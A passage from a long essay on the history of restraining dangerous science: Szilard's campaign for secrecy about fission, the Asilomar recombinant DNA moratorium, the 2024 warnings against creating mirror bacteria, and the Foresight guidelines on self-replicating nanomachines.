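He was much further ahead in thinking about what to do. In 1935 he had written to the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that people would think it too early to act until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. The leading British physicists found secrecy alien, thought his chain reaction unworkable, and suspected that he wanted money from his patents. When fission was discovered, he already had a plan and started recruiting within a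 few weeks.

### The campaign for silence

Szilard first approached Fermi, who was by then also in New York, at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Weart, both men said they wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the bomb would work and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might need to stop publishing, and he promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

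By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished their papers, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Fermi, outvoted by Szilard and Edward Teller, asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back.

Szilard's friends then won support for the pact surprisingly quickly from everyone they needed except the French. The physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris on 31 March. To protect scientists' credit for their discoveries, journals would still accept papers and record who had made a discovery first, but would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to wait, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan could work.

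### Joliot-Curie says no

Joliot-Curie and his two colleagues discussed the cable at length, and Weart reconstructs their reasons from papers and interviews:

- They believed in open science.
- They thought a bomb was many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs.
- They wanted to build nuclear power stations, and feared losing the funding if someone else published first.
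- They could not believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing.
- They expected copies to reach Germany anyway.

A mistake by a news service also weakened the case for the pact. An American press release described the French discovery as confirming work that the Washington group had announced in February. That group had actually seen a different, harmless effect, but to the French it looked as if the Americans were already leaking results. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard tried once more, and Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish now.

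The paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April and put the number of neutrons released per split atom between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and a military project followed immediately.

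Joliot-Curie's decision to publish was defensible given what he knew. He was right that the bomb as people then imagined it, several tons of ordinary uranium, would not work. But Szilard had the better argument about the stakes. A scientist who delayed a paper under this scheme lost little, because the journal would still record his priority, whereas a published result could not be made secret again.

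The silence might not have lasted, because anyone who had read about fission could ask how many neutrons it released, and a good laboratory could find out. The pact might have delayed the German project by some months. It would have delayed the British project less, because British laboratories were to receive the manuscripts.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard next persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that Germany might be working on a bomb. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which met on 21 October. Its first report described a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's history of the project.

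Wellerstein thinks the letter did not start the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, although many accounts, including Hargittai's, say it did. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs already knew about fission, and the navy was looking into it, so a similar committee would probably have appeared without the letter. The committee paid for small experiments and did not try to build a bomb. By about 1941 the American view was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs would take too much effort.

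British scientists changed that view. In 1941 a committee code-named MAUD concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, and sent its report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and began persuading influential Americans. The most important of them was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran wartime research. Bush took fission work away from Briggs's committee and by late 1942 had turned it into a production programme under the army.

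The spending supports Wellerstein's account. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years to September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Ord gives the letter more weight, and counts Szilard among the individuals who changed the course of the project. Grace's findings are closer to Wellerstein's. According to MIRI's summary, she concludes that the letter led to the Uranium Committee, but that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

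Sending the letter was reasonable given what Szilard knew about Hitler and fission in 1939. If Wellerstein is right, the letter deserves little credit or blame for the Allied bomb.

### Secrecy succeeds a year late

Szilard kept urging physicists not to publish after the French refusal. In February 1940 he held back his own paper, in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. That spring he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper explaining how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself split. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner also agreed to delay publication.

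The government would not help, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had discussed the problem with Szilard, argued for censorship at the National Research Council, a scientific body, and became head of a small committee on uranium papers. That month two scientists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium, unaware of what it implied, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. As France was collapsing, Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to the committee before printing them. They agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

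Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. Through it, physicists learned to think about security and created their first serious system for reviewing papers. Civilian officials took over the system, and by 1943 the army had absorbed it. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but it became permanent. Collingridge would have called this a high control cost, which nobody accounted for in 1939.

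Silence also gave something away. Soviet physicists noticed that famous American names had disappeared from the journals and guessed the reason, according to Ord.

### Did the withheld results matter?

Germany is the best test of the campaign because Szilard's main aim was to keep results from German physicists. The table, which draws mainly on Weart and Ord, compares what those physicists could read with what they did.

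| Result | Published or withheld | What happened in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Each split atom releases several neutrons | Published, April 1939 | Scientists alerted officials, and a military project began |
| Szilard's calculations for a reactor | Withheld, February 1940 | Physicists mostly used an inefficient layout until February 1945 |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons | Withheld, spring 1940 | Physicists measured a much higher figure in 1941, and the army ruled out carbon in 1942 |
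| Reactors can make plutonium | Withheld, May 1940 | Physicists worked it out themselves in July 1940 |
| Neptunium, the first step to plutonium | Published, June 1940 | Physicists apparently missed the paper |

Withholding Turner's paper therefore gained about two months. The last row shows that open publication does not guarantee readers. Soviet scientists also published good measurements of carbon in 1940, but these seem to have gone unnoticed in the countries that most needed them.

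The carbon result is the best known. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and the practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Weart suggested that publishing the American figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because the Germans wrongly rejected graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Ord likewise calls the German error a surprisingly important stumbling block.

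Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and disagree. In January 1941 Walther Bothe let neutrons spread through a sphere of the best graphite that the firm Siemens made, and measured how far they travelled. Physicists on both sides then used the same formula:

*a* = 1 / (3 × *N*² × *s* × *L*²)

Here *a* is each atom's tendency to absorb a neutron, *s* is its tendency to scatter one, *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, and *L* is the distance neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them. Bothe found an *L* of 36 centimetres, which gave an *a* of 9.2 millibarns. He attributed 1.7 of that to impurities and concluded that pure carbon absorbed 7.5. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so Bothe judged graphite unsuitable.

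Everyone, including Fermi, used a value of *s* that was about a fifth too low, which made the absorption look too high. When Park and colleagues corrected it, they got an absorption of 7.7 for Bothe's graphite and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Most of the difference came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. Most of the boron had escaped when Bothe burned a sample to test it, and Fermi lost boron the same way when he burned a sample that month. The graphites Fermi tested in 1942 were purer, with corrected values from 5.5 down to 4.1.

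The Germans worked out that the problem was Bothe's graphite rather than carbon itself without seeing Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0, which would have given them good reason to suspect it. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months, and the army's review of February 1942 acknowledged it. The reviewers rejected graphite because they believed nobody could make it purer. Park and colleagues think that was a fair judgement for a country short of coke, the raw material. Imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry needed what was left. The Americans succeeded in 1942 largely because a Pennsylvania firm had found an unusually pure local coke.

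However, a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite heated to a higher temperature, which removes other impurities but leaves the boron.

Szilard's reactor paper may have been the more valuable secret. In July 1939 he had worked out the best layout for a reactor, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced evenly through the graphite. The Germans mostly stacked their uranium in layers, which Ord says undoubtedly slowed them. They didn't try a lattice until February 1945, and it brought them very close to a working reactor a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

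Even with a working reactor in 1942, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. The German army had handed the work to a civilian ministry that year because it judged that the work would not decide the war, and the American project needed 125,000 workers at its peak. MIRI reports Grace's conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that the project fell far behind for other reasons. This seems right, but it does not make the secrecy a mistake, because nobody in New York in 1940 could have known how badly the German project would go.

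### The race against Germany

Szilard was right that someone could build an atomic bomb, but he overestimated how close Germany was to building one. That mistake had larger consequences than withholding any of his papers did.

As Ord says, a key reason Britain and the United States both began their programmes was fear of facing a German bomb without one of their own. The fear was reasonable in 1939, because Germans had discovered fission, Germany had excellent physicists, and its War Office had started a project within four months of the news. The Allies could have found out more about how that project was going, but for years they did surprisingly little spying on it, even while they sabotaged the plant in Norway that supplied its heavy water.

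In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. Szilard, who had done much to interest the government in the bomb, organised a petition by 70 scientists against using it on Japan, which had only a small programme of its own. The petition failed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945.

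This corresponds to *q*, the speeding-up term in the worked example. People who feared a bomb in the wrong hands built one first. The war was partly to blame, and the bomb would probably have come eventually, since five countries were already working on fission. But without the fear of Germany, it is hard to imagine any government spending $1.8 billion to build one by 1945. Szilard was not the only source of that fear, since the British scientists who convinced Bush had reached it on their own.

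The bombing of Hiroshima also revealed that an atomic bomb could be built, which Ord considers one of the bomb's most important secrets. Until then, any government that paid for such a programme risked getting nothing. Once the Soviet Union knew that the money would produce a weapon, it immediately expanded its own project.

Several of those involved had foreseen this second race. During the war, Bush urged the secretary of war to plan for international control of atomic weapons before any other country had them. In September 1945 he told President Truman that a secret race could lead to "a very unhappy world". According to Wellerstein, even many military men favoured international control at first, but they dropped the idea as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

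## Have biologists gained by halting research early?

Szilard asked physicists to keep dangerous results to themselves. In 1974, biologists publicly halted some of their own experiments. In 2024, another group of biologists asked colleagues never to make an organism that nobody yet knows how to make.

The 1974 halt concerned recombinant DNA, which researchers make by cutting DNA from two organisms with an enzyme and joining the pieces. They then put it into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein the added gene encodes.

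### Paul Berg's halted experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how Janet Mertz, the graduate student who was to do the work, described the plan that summer on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and urged Berg to stop.

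Berg saw no real danger at first. But he talked to colleagues, and that winter decided that nobody in his laboratory would put the hybrid DNA into a living cell. Mertz had already dropped her project. In 1972 she helped discover a much easier way of joining DNA. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put the joined DNA into bacteria, she replied that she had sterilised it instead.

Only one laboratory had stopped, and others soon went ahead. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had used the new method to combine DNA from related bacteria and grow it in *E. coli*. By October they had done the same with frog DNA, in an experiment with Berg's student John Morrow. Yi thinks Berg's restraint inadvertently gave them the opportunity. By holding back, Berg's group lost the credit for cloning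 the first animal gene and did not stop the technique from spreading.

Berg had better grounds for worrying about how biologists worked. In 1973 he had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and the tests showed that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none reported falling ill.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Boyer announced the first results at a conference in June 1973. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In a letter published on 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist. The other would link genes from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter. Grace found that everybody obeyed the moratorium,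 including people who disagreed with it, although nobody had the power to enforce it.

The moratorium was meant to last until a conference could assess the risks. According to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025), about 150 people gathered for it on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Most were American scientists, and 16 were journalists. The organisers doubted that the scientists would agree on anything and hoped to avoid a vote. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. Grace reports that this scared the audience into producing recommendations. The participants insisted on voting the next day and overwhelmingly approved the organisers' proposals.

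The proposals ended the moratorium and replaced it with graded safety rules. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists four levels of containment, minimal, low, moderate and high, and the conference judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. Scientists were to contain the organisms physically, by working in suitably equipped laboratories, and biologically, by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

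The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in July 1976 and required its grantees to follow them. It began relaxing them in late 1978. By then, biologists had found that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, which bacteria seemed unable to process, so an animal gene was less likely to work in a bacterium than people had feared. By 2015, when Grace wrote her study, the guidelines constrained very little of this research.

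### What the biologists gained

Grace concludes that the organisms people feared in 1975 turned out to be almost non-existent. After the rules were relaxed, biologists did a vast number of such experiments with few precautions, and the feared epidemics did not occur, which is good evidence for her conclusion. Scientists have also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so mixing it in a laboratory was less novel than it seemed.

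The halt therefore averted little or no harm from recombinant organisms. Its clearest benefit was safer laboratories. The field was attracting scientists who had never been trained to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The Asilomar rules forced them to learn safe handling, which Berg and the geneticist George Church both count among the most important results of the conference. This was general preparation, because the training was useful whether or not recombinant organisms were dangerous.

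The scientists also kept control of their own field. Congress considered legislation but never passed any specifically for recombinant DNA, and Berg told Grace that openly admitting the dangers had won biologists a good deal of public trust. Towns around Boston wrote their own rules for the research, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that these rules enabled a commercial industry to operate there rather than hindering the work. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world.

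These precautions delayed research only modestly. The moratorium lasted seven months, though the stricter categories slowed some work for longer. The NIH required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, for cloning the natural human insulin gene. Boyer, who had founded Genentech in 1976, did not want to work in one, so the company made an artificial gene from chemicals instead. The rules were meant to keep unknown stretches of animal or viral DNA out of bacteria, so they did not cover artificial genes, which contained none. Unlike the German army in 1915, Genentech got around the wording of the rules without defeating their purpose, and by September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin.

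It is harder to say what would have happened if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria were tougher than their makers believed, and Grace doubts that the scientists could easily have devised stricter precautions. She is also unsure that they would have shut down much of their field. Many wanted to get back to work, and some opposed any restriction on science. Several of those involved noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the experiment had been his.

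Not everyone followed the rules once researchers were competing to be first. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned rat insulin genes using a carrier molecule that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi writes that the researcher's colleagues discovered the breach in February, kept studying the clones for a time and eventually destroyed them. An observer of Boyer's laboratory in that period reported that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach did no known harm, but it shows that scientists who obey a short moratorium may be less careful about the rules that follow.

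The case is a poor model for anyone preparing decades ahead, because laboratories could already do the experiments and one of the worrying molecules already existed. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. He knew of nobody who had foreseen such efficient methods.

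### Critics of Asilomar

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it. He voted against the proposals at Asilomar, as did Cohen and another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes Watson heckling that the scientists could not even measure the risks. He thought there was no danger and that everybody should get on with their experiments. He was right about the organisms, but being unable to measure a risk is a poor reason to ignore it, and he could have made the same argument if the organisms had been dangerous.

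Other critics thought the conference's agenda was too narrow. At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, but left him out after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research. That same year, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that the meeting had given no explicit thought to the broader social and ethical implications (quoted by the French campaign site Inf'OGM, 2025).

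Baltimore and Berg argue that the meeting succeeded because its agenda was narrow. Biologists could settle which safety cabinet or airlock an experiment needed, but had no special authority on eugenics. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but it doesn't justify the choice of participants. The organisers left out experts in public health and the environment, who were relevant even to the narrow question of safety and had less to gain from the research continuing.

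Leaving weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a huge secret biological weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. But discussing weapons there would hardly have stopped the programme, since even the treaty banning them, which came into force a month later, did not.

The participants also avoided the subject of money. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter asking others to hold back. Berg found out shortly before the conference and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. When Robert Helling, one of Cohen's collaborators, asked about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the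 NIH rules. Cobb thinks that if the patent had been common knowledge, people would have seen the attempt at self-regulation as a way of getting rich quick.

### The reassessments of 2025

Judgements published around the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference differ mostly over what counts as success. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) concede that the fears were greatly overstated but still call the conference a remarkable success story, because the research went on to produce insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Those products show that the field could advance under the rules, but not that it needed them.

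Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar established the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and that this may have secured their autonomy for a while but eventually bred distrust. If so, some of the trust that Berg valued came at the expense of trust later. Distrust of biotechnology has many other sources, though, so it is hard to know how much of it Asilomar caused.

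The 300 people who met at Asilomar in February 2025 included social scientists, activists, and researchers from China and poorer countries, groups that had been absent in 1975. They covered so many subjects and came from such different backgrounds that they could not agree on a single set of rules. Instead, they published 27 separate statements, each backed by at least a tenth of the participants. Cobb, who attended, concludes that people should debate whether to develop a technology, or even to invent it, before it becomes a commercial reality. One of the statements concerned a technology that is not yet commercial.

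### What is mirror life?

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but one can't be rotated to match the other. Living things almost always use only one form of a given molecule. The amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed.

This matters because molecules in living things work by fitting together. An enzyme fits its target as a glove fits a hand, and a right hand does not fit properly into a left glove. Chemists already make mirror-image versions of small proteins and short stretches of DNA. These are promising as drugs because enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so they last longer in the body.

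A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution would have to reverse every important molecule at once. Biologists might one day assemble one, but they would first need to learn how to build an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts, which nobody has done, and then repeat the process with mirror parts. James Smith, who directs a fund set up to discuss the problem, puts the likely cost at $500 million to $1 billion, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

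For years, some biologists found mirror life attractive and even thought it safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how Ed Regis and George Church proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a sealed-off world for experiments, reasoning that it would not interact with other organisms. In February 2019, about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to come up with bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

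### The warning of December 2024

Church was also one of 38 scientists who warned against mirror life in *Science* five years later. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write that most of them were sceptical at first, and that some had hoped to create such organisms themselves. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. They argue that mirror life is dangerous because of the same property that had made it look safe.

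1. *Food.* A mirror bacterium could not digest most ordinary nutrients, which have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness at all, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone. They are present in soil, in water and inside the body. Engineers could also equip a mirror bacterium to consume ordinary glucose.
2. *Infection.* Bacteria regularly slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules. To raise a full response, it also has to cut their proteins into pieces, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked. It would need no special adaptation to its host, so it might infect people, animals and plants alike.
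3. *Spread.* The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could persist in the environment, evolve, and infect its hosts again and again.

Scientists might try to contain a mirror bacterium by making it depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues argue that it could evolve to survive without the nutrient, and that once it existed, somebody could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field.

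They estimate that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. They recommend that nobody be allowed to pursue it, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that governments prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring who buys the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA, but they want no new restrictions on ordinary work with mirror molecules.

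### Where the effort stands

The warning has received a lot of official support. Germany's central committee on biological safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The Asilomar anniversary statement on mirror life says nobody should create it unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.

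The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) judges that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. It describes the years that remain as a window in which to act. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, calls on countries to agree on clear red lines through a dedicated global forum. In July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy for ensuring that nobody creates mirror life, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on a Russian-language news site. The site reports RAND's concern that watching for harm and correcting mistakes, the usual method, might come too late once a viable organism existed.

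These endorsements are less independent than their number suggests. WHO relies heavily on the *Science* article, and two of the article's 38 authors sat on the expert panel that advised the British government. The German review is better evidence because people outside the group of 38 checked the analysis.

Governments have done much less than their advisers recommend and have not agreed on a binding ban. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist, told The Biologist he was disappointed that no moratorium had followed at once. Scientists met again in Singapore in September 2026. The Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. BBC Science Focus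 reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China funded work towards it, in some cases as recently as 2019.

### Is the danger overstated?

The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) contains the best collection of doubts, from a panel of experts who met in London in January 2025. The panel pointed out that mismatched molecules could protect the host as well as the bacterium. Many bacteria cause disease by locking on to human cells or entering them, and a mirror bacterium might be unable to do either. Nobody knows whether this would outweigh its ability to evade the immune system. Some existing antibiotics would also work on an infected patient. The panel thought mirror life was at least decades away, if anyone could make it at all.

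The point about locking on to cells is a good one, but a bacterium could do harm without locking on to them, by growing inside the body and taking up space, oxygen and food. The panel accepted that even a little growth might be harmful. The dispute is therefore about how fast a mirror bacterium could grow on the food available, and how much of the immune response would still work against it.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point to anthrax as a clue to the second question. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of a mirror-form amino acid, and a vaccine based on that coat makes the body produce antibodies. The immune system can therefore respond to at least some mirror-form molecules, though they would not want to rely on this kind of response for survival. They also raise the possibility, while acknowledging that they have no evidence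 for it, that mirror microbes already live on Earth undetected, in which case other life may be able to cope with them. They still conclude that the risks of creating a mirror organism far outweigh the benefits.

Hardly any of the critics want to build a mirror organism, but they worry more about what else a ban would stop. The London panel warned that a ban on all "mirror life" research could end promising work on mirror molecules, including drugs that might slow the spread of antibiotic resistance. Even a well-drafted rule would hinder some useful work. A limit on the length of mirror DNA would make it harder to assemble a mirror genome, but it would also obstruct people who want to store data in long mirror strands because they decay slowly.

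The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, but ordinary ones cannot build mirror proteins. Chemists can make these proteins only slowly and in small amounts, so a mirror ribosome would be very useful to drug companies. It would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell, and WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should build one. Adamala and colleagues think chemists can find other ways to manufacture mirror proteins. The London panel was less confident, and counted large-scale production as a key reason to want a mirror organism.

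Gillum and Daemmrich suggest a compromise in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. Low-risk research would continue, work on anything that copies itself would face restrictions, and reaching certain scientific milestones would trigger a new review. This would suit a technology whose dangers become clearer step by step, but it depends on reviewers being willing to say no late, when a company may already have spent a great deal of money.

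### The two cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror bacteria in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Almost none; laboratories could already do the experiments | Estimates run from 10 to 50 years |
| Feedback | Poor at first, but contained experiments soon showed that officials could relax the rules | Scientists can test mirror molecules, but cannot safely test the organism itself |
| Commercial pressure | A patent application within four months and a company within two years | Interest in mirror drugs, but no known project to build an organism |
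| Cost of wrongly going ahead | An outbreak of a new disease | Possibly lethal infections across many species, with no way to undo them |
| Cost of wrongly stopping | Delay to research that later produced important medicines | Loss of a possible way to make mirror proteins in bulk |

The biologists of 1975 could easily correct the mistake of being too strict. They started with strict rules, watched what happened and loosened them. Officials in the American swine flu campaign of 1976 could not correct their mistakes this way, because nobody can undo a vaccination. With mirror life, this kind of correction is possible only until somebody makes a mirror bacterium that can survive outside the laboratory.

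One can therefore support a ban without believing that catastrophe is likely, because there is little to lose by stopping. The ban on gas shells passed easily in 1899 for the same reason, but it failed when armies found a use for gas. A ban on mirror life will be harder to maintain if a mirror bacterium turns out to be the cheapest way to make a valuable drug, and scientists are not good at foreseeing such uses. In 1974, few of them realized how much money could be made by cloning genes with plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA that Cohen studied.

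Berg's experience supports acting before people expect commercial products from the research. He told Grace that the prospect of such products eventually made people lose interest in banning recombinant DNA. Their loss of interest did no harm, because the research was safe.

### What would show that the effort had helped?

If nobody has made a mirror bacterium by 2035, that will prove very little, because most experts did not expect one by then. Better evidence would be somebody who had the money and skill to make one but gave up because of the warning. There are already signs of this, as several scientists who wrote the *Science* article have dropped their own ambition to make one. But none of them was close to succeeding, and some might have lost interest regardless.

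It might later be possible to compare countries. If laboratories under a ban stopped short of making a mirror ribosome or a complete mirror genome while laboratories elsewhere made them, the ban would deserve the credit for the difference. But it would not have made anyone much safer, since a single laboratory is enough to release a bacterium. Records of suppliers refusing suspicious orders would be more reassuring.

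Scientists can already investigate, in part, whether the danger is real. They can measure how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, and how well ordinary bacteria grow in blood or soil on nutrients without handedness. Adamala and colleagues favour some of this research, as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key components. If immune cells coped well, the alarm would begin to look false, and governments could relax the rules as the NIH did. If the cells failed to respond, the case for a permanent ban would be stronger. The London panel cautioned that many of the risks will remain unknown unless somebody creates a mirror bacterium, so these tests are unlikely to settle the question completely.

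The effort could also do harm, and there would be evidence of that too. Funders might start rejecting proposals for harmless mirror drugs because the word "mirror" had become alarming. A group looking for a weapon might learn of the idea from the published warnings. There is no public sign so far that any group has done so, and a weapon that could kill its makers and everyone else would appeal to very few people.

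## Did fear of self-replicating nanomachines do harm?

Nearly forty years before biologists warned about mirror bacteria, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined a machine that could do similar damage. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed *assemblers*, devices far smaller than a cell that would build objects by guiding molecules into place and making them bond. Drexler expected assemblers to build anything with absolute precision and no pollution, and to give people something close to immortality, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

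An assembler working alone would be almost useless. The chemist Richard Smalley later calculated that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Drexler proposed that assemblers copy themselves first. If each one made a copy every 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. If the raw materials lasted, the copies would outweigh the Earth within two days.

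This solution also created the danger. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. In 2000 Freitas worked out one limit on it. Machines that took apart so much living matter would give off heat, so they could not do it both quickly and unnoticed. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months. That would leave time to respond if a response had already been prepared.

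### Safety rules for machines nobody could build

Drexler thought somebody would eventually build assemblers, so instead of a ban he wanted democracies to build them first, work in sealed laboratories and develop defences. He co-founded the Foresight Institute in California to help society prepare. In February 1999 the institute and a sister organisation held a workshop in Monterey, which led to a set of safety guidelines.

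The guidelines' main rule was that nobody should build a machine able to copy itself in the natural environment. They also recommended making any self-replicating machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, and encrypting its instructions so that any copying error would scramble them. Biologists distrust the first safeguard for mirror bacteria, which could evolve around it. Encryption might prevent a machine from evolving in this way, but it would not stop someone from deliberately building one without the safeguards.

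The Foresight Institute's 2004 revision of its guidelines let companies score their own compliance, though none had any dangerous technology to assess. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), the sixth draft, followed in April 2006. The guidelines took few resources and restricted no real research, but there was no feedback on whether they would work.

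### Bill Joy's alarm

The idea of grey goo reached a much larger audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay also covered robots and engineered organisms. Markoff (2000) called Joy an unlikely prophet because the computer industry was usually so optimistic.

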